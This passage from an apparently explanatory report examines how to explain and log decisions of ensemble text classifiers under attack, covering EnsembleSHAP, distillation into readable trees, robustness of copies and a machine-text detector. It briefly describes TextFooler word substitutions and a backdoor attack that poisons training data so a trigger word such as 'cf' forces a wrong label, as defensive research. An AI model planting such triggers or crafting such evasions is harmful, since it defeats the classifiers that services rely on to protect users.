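EnsembleSHAP is less impressive at identifying the words an attacker changed. On average, TextFooler had changed 2.3 of EnsembleSHAP's ten highest-scoring words on SST-2, 3.4 on IMDb and 4.4 on AG News. Shapley values did about as well on SST-2 (2.4) and AG News (4.3), but worse on IMDb (2.5). Wang and Jia also switched off TextFooler's check on sentence similarity, so its substitutions were very loose. In one news item, "Chicago Board Options Exchange said Tuesday" became "boodle gameboard alternative Exchange aforesaid Tues".

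It did much better against a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a meaningless word such as "cf" triggers the wrong label. On IMDb, the five highest-scoring words included 89% of the planted triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values.

### A guarantee that the altered words rank highly

Wang and Jia also calculate how many of an attacker's words must appear among the highest-scoring words. For example, if each copy of a 20-word review keeps four words, each word appears in 20% of the copies. Suppose 65% of the copies vote "positive" and 35% vote "negative", and an attacker flips the result by changing one word. At least 15% of all copies must have switched their vote, and only the 20% containing the changed word could do so. At least three quarters of the copies with that word therefore vote "negative" after the attack.

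An unaltered word shares about 16% of its copies (3 in 19) with the altered one, so its share of "negative" votes can rise by at most 16 percentage points. It can outrank the altered word only if at least 59% of its copies voted "negative" before the attack. If fewer than five words meet that condition, the altered word must be among the top five.

When several words are altered, the proof assumes their scores for the new label rise by at least $\Delta/2k$ in total, where $\Delta$ is the original winner's lead over that label. This holds for one altered word and two classes, but not in general. Suppose three classes have 60%, 30% and 10% of the votes. If the attack moves 23 points from the first class to the third and 4 points from the first to the second, the second class wins with 34% after gaining only 4 points, although the proof assumes at least 15. Even with two classes, copies with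 several altered words can switch away from the new label and lower those words' scores. The certificates for AG News, which has four classes, are therefore better read as estimates.

The calculation also starts from the votes on the original text, which a service that receives an attacked message doesn't have. The certificate can be used to measure how reliable the method is on a set of test texts, but it can't guarantee that the list of words in a particular flag is correct. Wang and Jia used 10,000 copies per text to get tight estimates. Computing the certificate took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, not counting the 10,000 runs of the classifier.

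### Copying the ensemble into one readable model

EnsembleSHAP works only for votes over random subsets of one input. For any ensemble, another approach is to train a single readable model to imitate it. Domingos (1998) did this for ensembles of if-then rule sets with a method called CMM. CMM generates many artificial examples, labels them with the ensemble, adds the original training data, and learns one new rule set from the combined data.

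On 26 datasets, the copy kept on average 60% of the ensemble's accuracy gain over a single rule set. It was typically two to six times as complex as a rule set learned directly from the data. If the direct version had 20 rules, the copy might have 40 to 120, which is a lot but still possible to read.

A copy can be about as accurate as the ensemble and still make different decisions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained one recurrent network to copy an ensemble of five on IMDb reviews. The ensemble's accuracy was 82.2% and the copy's was 81.2%, but the two gave the same label to only 90.8% of the reviews, so the copy can't explain the ensemble's decisions on the rest. The copy was also a neural network, so although it took less computation to run than the ensemble, it was no more readable.

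A single decision tree can reproduce a random forest's decisions exactly. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that makes the same decision as the forest on every possible input. They prove that finding it is NP-hard, but they solve the problem for six small datasets with 7 to 17 features, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each.

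| Model | Leaves, average of six datasets | Leaves, breast cancer data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest of ten trees | 51 | 61 | 80.4% |
| Exact copy with the least depth | 567 | 2,279 | 80.4% |
| Exact copy with the fewest leaves | 227 | 890 | 80.4% |
| Least-depth copy after pruning | 33 | 36 | 80.3% |

A tree with 890 leaves is too large to read, and *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) also warns that born-again trees can grow too large to interpret. To make the trees smaller, Vidal and colleagues prune every split that has no training examples on one side. The pruned trees are small enough to read, and their accuracy is almost unchanged.

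The computing time grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method can't handle raw text with its thousands of possible words. WDR's detector is a better candidate because its trees take scores as input instead of words. The method would need some changes, because the detector adds up its trees' outputs instead of taking a majority vote.

### Whether the copy is as robust

A single tree that exactly copies an ensemble is equally robust, because the same inputs fool both. The tree may still help attackers who get hold of it, because it is easier to search for those inputs than the ensemble is.

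Pruning may weaken the defence. It changes the tree's behaviour only in regions without training examples, and an attacker has good reason to look for inputs there. Ordinary test data would hardly show any damage, because it resembles the training data. Vidal and colleagues measured accuracy only on such data, so somebody would have to attack the pruned tree to find out whether it is less robust.

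Neural copies of robust text classifiers have kept little of their robustness. In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to copy two versions of BERT on SST-2, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Under TextFooler attacks, the originals scored 12.4% and 21.3%, while their copies scored 7.1% and 7.3% respectively, so the second copy inherited almost none of the extra robustness. Training it on attacked texts as well raised its score only to 7.9%. The adversarially trained BERT was a single model and not very robust itself, so an ensemble might pass on more robustness.

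Evidence from images is mixed on whether copies of robust models are also robust. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that a copy of a robust model was more robust than a normally trained network, and that attacking the copy during training made it more robust still. But *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust originals can produce copies that are not very robust.

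Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*: some training images are too hard for a small network to learn robustly. If the model it copies is confident about these images, the small network memorizes irrelevant noise to match it, which later makes the copy easier to fool. A less confident original does less harm. Members of an ensemble often disagree about hard cases, which makes their average less confident, so an ensemble might be a good model to copy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that several robust models together can produce a more robust copy than one.

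A service can avoid the problem by using the ensemble to make decisions and the copy only to explain them. It should then measure how often the two agree on attacked texts as well as ordinary ones, because the flagged texts are the ones that need explaining. Rudin points out that even when the two agree, the copy may have reached the same label for a different reason.

### Reporting what each member found

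If some members of the ensemble are interpretable, the service can report their findings directly. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to detect machine-written text rather than tampering. Its way of presenting evidence would also suit a detector of adversarial text.

The system uses three kinds of evidence. Fifteen measures describe style and readability, such as word length and the share of words used only once. Six others measure how predictable the sentences are to a language model. The third kind is the score of a neural detector. An XGBoost model combines all 22 numbers into one probability, and the system shows how much each number shifted the logit towards "AI" or "human".

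| Evidence | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style and readability | 89.0% | 0.917 |
| Neural detector | 87.0% | 0.906 |
| Predictability of sentences | 85.6% | 0.887 |
| All three | 95.8% | 0.969 |

People can interpret only the style measures. Adding the other two kinds of evidence removes more than 60% of the errors, so a version that used only the style measures would be much less accurate. The full system still flagged 5.3% of human texts. Its training and test texts came from the same generators and covered the same subjects, so it may do worse on text from newer models.

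Readers may understand a measure but not why it supports a particular verdict. According to the instructions for the system's written explanations, an average sentence length below 20 tokens or between 29 and 36 counts towards "AI", while one between 20 and 27 counts towards "human". A student whose sentences average 32 tokens could learn that this counted against them but would find it hard to see why.

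Users can also subtract a measure's contribution from the logit. If the logit is 2 (a probability of 0.88) and the neural detector contributed 1.5, the adjusted logit is 0.5 (a probability of 0.62). Marchenko Breneur and colleagues warn that this is not what the system would predict without the neural detector, because the subtraction doesn't run the model again.

A language model then writes a short explanation from these numbers. Two other language models judged 98.6% and 94.5% of the explanations faithful to the numbers, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which ones were unfaithful. One of the two is also from the same family as the model that wrote the explanations. The test doesn't show whether the explanations help readers understand the decisions.

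### Stable explanations and faithful ones

Some evidence suggests that ensembles can also improve explanations. For *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained hundreds of neural networks on the same data, changing only the random starting values or leaving out one training example. They used gradients to find the features that mattered most to each prediction. On a dataset of German loan applicants, two networks with different starting values shared on average only 1.35 of their top five features for the same applicant. A single network's top five features for two different applicants had an average of 1.0 in common, so the choice of network mattered almost as much as the choice of applicant.

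Averaging the attributions of several networks made them more consistent. Across the seven datasets, simple ensembles roughly doubled agreement on key measures, and agreement rose with the number of members. The datasets contained tables or images but no text. A service that retrains its model every month would give users more consistent reasons with an ensemble than with a single network.

Black and colleagues also have the ensemble abstain unless the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a statistically significant margin, at the 5% level. An ensemble of five can never pass this test, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% probability of occurring by chance. An ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes for the same class. With ten or more members, separately trained ensembles never contradicted each other on the test data. Ensembles of 20 abstained on less than 4% of cases in six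 of the datasets, and on up to 16.5% of the German loan applications. A moderation system could send the cases it abstains on to a person.

Stable explanations can still be unfaithful. A method that always named the first five words of a message would be perfectly stable but useless. Black and colleagues prove that two models can give the same label to every input while their gradients differ almost everywhere, so gradients may reveal little about why a model chose its label.

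Averaging can mislead in another way. Suppose seven of ten spam filters block a message only because of "prize", and the other three only because of "link". The average attribution is 0.7 for "prize" and 0.3 for "link", and retraining might give much the same numbers each time. But under majority voting, removing "prize" lets the message through, while removing "link" changes nothing. The average correctly describes what the members relied on, but it doesn't tell a user which words to change. Rerunning the vote with each word removed in turn would show that.

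### What to record when an ensemble flags a text

A log should therefore record the members' reasons separately from the reason for the final verdict. The table shows a possible entry, with invented scores, for the earlier message that three filters each blocked for a different word.

| Record | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text, including character codes | "Urgent: claim your prize at this link"; no hidden characters | Reveals invisible characters and look-alike letters |
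| Version of each member and any random seed | A 2.1, B 1.4, C 3.0; no randomness | Lets an engineer repeat the decision |
| Score and verdict of each member | A 0.91, B 0.88, C 0.84; all "spam" | Shows disagreement and which member an attacker may have targeted |
| Voting rule and margin | Majority; three votes to none | Shows how close the decision was |
| Main reason for each member, and the method that found it | A "urgent", B "prize", C "link"; removal of single words | Helps an analyst find the attacker's edits |
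| Tests of the whole ensemble | Blocked without any one of the words; allowed without any two | Gives a reason that is true of the final verdict |
| Result of any review | Reviewer confirmed spam | Lets the service measure its false alarms |

The sixth row matters most to a user who contests the block. Filling it in takes six more runs of each filter, one for each single word and each pair. For long texts, the service can test only the few words the members ranked highest, and the log should list the combinations the service tried.

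If the system cleans or repairs texts, the log should also include the repaired version and its new label. It should record which component produced each part of the explanation. In IT-DT, for example, the classifier that picked the suspicious words was separate from the detector that flagged the text.

The service can recreate every copy in a random-masking vote from the seed and the number of copies, so it doesn't have to store thousands of them. But it must keep the old versions of its models, because a retrained classifier may vote differently on the same copies.

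The sender of a blocked message shouldn't see all of this. Attackers can use the members' scores to guide a search, and spammers can use a list of the words that triggered the block to decide what to change. A bank could reasonably give a known customer the results of the removal tests, while a service that filters messages from anonymous senders might offer only a review by a person who can read the full entry.
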